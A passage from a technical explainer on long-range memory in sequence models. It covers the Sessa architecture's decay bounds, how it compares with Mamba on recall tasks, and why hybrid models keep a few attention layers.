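Horbatko's general theorem allows uneven weights if no weight exceeds c/t for some constant c and |γ| never exceeds a maximum γ_max. If γ_max c < 1, the influence at distance s is at most a constant times s^(−β), with β = 1 − γ_max c. This is an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that an old token keeps any influence. With equal weights, the architecture can reach the limit.

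A slow decline also does not ensure recall, because every other token's influence declines slowly too. A further theorem shows that a deep Sessa network can select one early token, suppress the others, and keep the selected token's influence from declining with distance or even increase it. But the proof constructs a network for a given position and maximum length, and does not show that training would find it.

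The comparison with Mamba assumes that ΣΔ grows at least in proportion to distance. ΣΔ can grow more slowly when Mamba filters out irrelevant tokens, as in the induction task, where its accuracy was still perfect after a million tokens. Sessa's advantage therefore applies to texts in which neither model can distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

In small experiments with matched parameter counts, Sessa correctly classified 86 percent of sequences in which two informative passages were hidden in noise, compared with 79 percent for a transformer. On a difficult version of associative recall, Sessa got 15 percent of tokens right and the transformer 12 percent. Mamba-2 learned neither task, scoring 5 and 0.2 percent. Horbatko regards this as consistent with exponential forgetting, but fast initial decay can also make a model slower to learn retrieval, and the experiment does not distinguish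 between the two explanations. On short stories, Sessa had a higher perplexity than both other models, and removing its feedback lowered the perplexity.

Sessa changes both the decay and the capacity, and it avoids exponential forgetting. But it loses the main advantage of a selective state-space model, because it has to keep information about every earlier token. It therefore has no fixed-size state, and its computation grows with the square of the text's length.

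### Why hybrids keep some attention

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, accepting some of attention's extra memory and compute to improve recall. Shen and colleagues note that attention recalls better because it stores every token separately. An ordinary attention layer with a width of 2,048 stores 4,096 numbers per token. After 16 tokens, it holds as many numbers as the entire state of a Mamba layer of that width, and it continues to grow. The attention layers therefore add capacity that does not depend on decay, while the recurrent layers keep total memory and compute down.

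Mamba-3 is designed to be used alone or interleaved with attention, and Lahoti and colleagues report strong language-modelling results for both. The block-diffusion hybrid in *Fixed State, Long Reach*, also from 2026, uses attention in 5 of its 28 layers, so its store of past tokens grows about 18 percent as fast as that of a model with attention in every layer.

Adding attention does not by itself make recall reliable beyond the training length. At 16,000 tokens, the hybrid model with attention found far fewer passkeys than the pure Mamba-2 model, partly because of the hybrid's position encoding.
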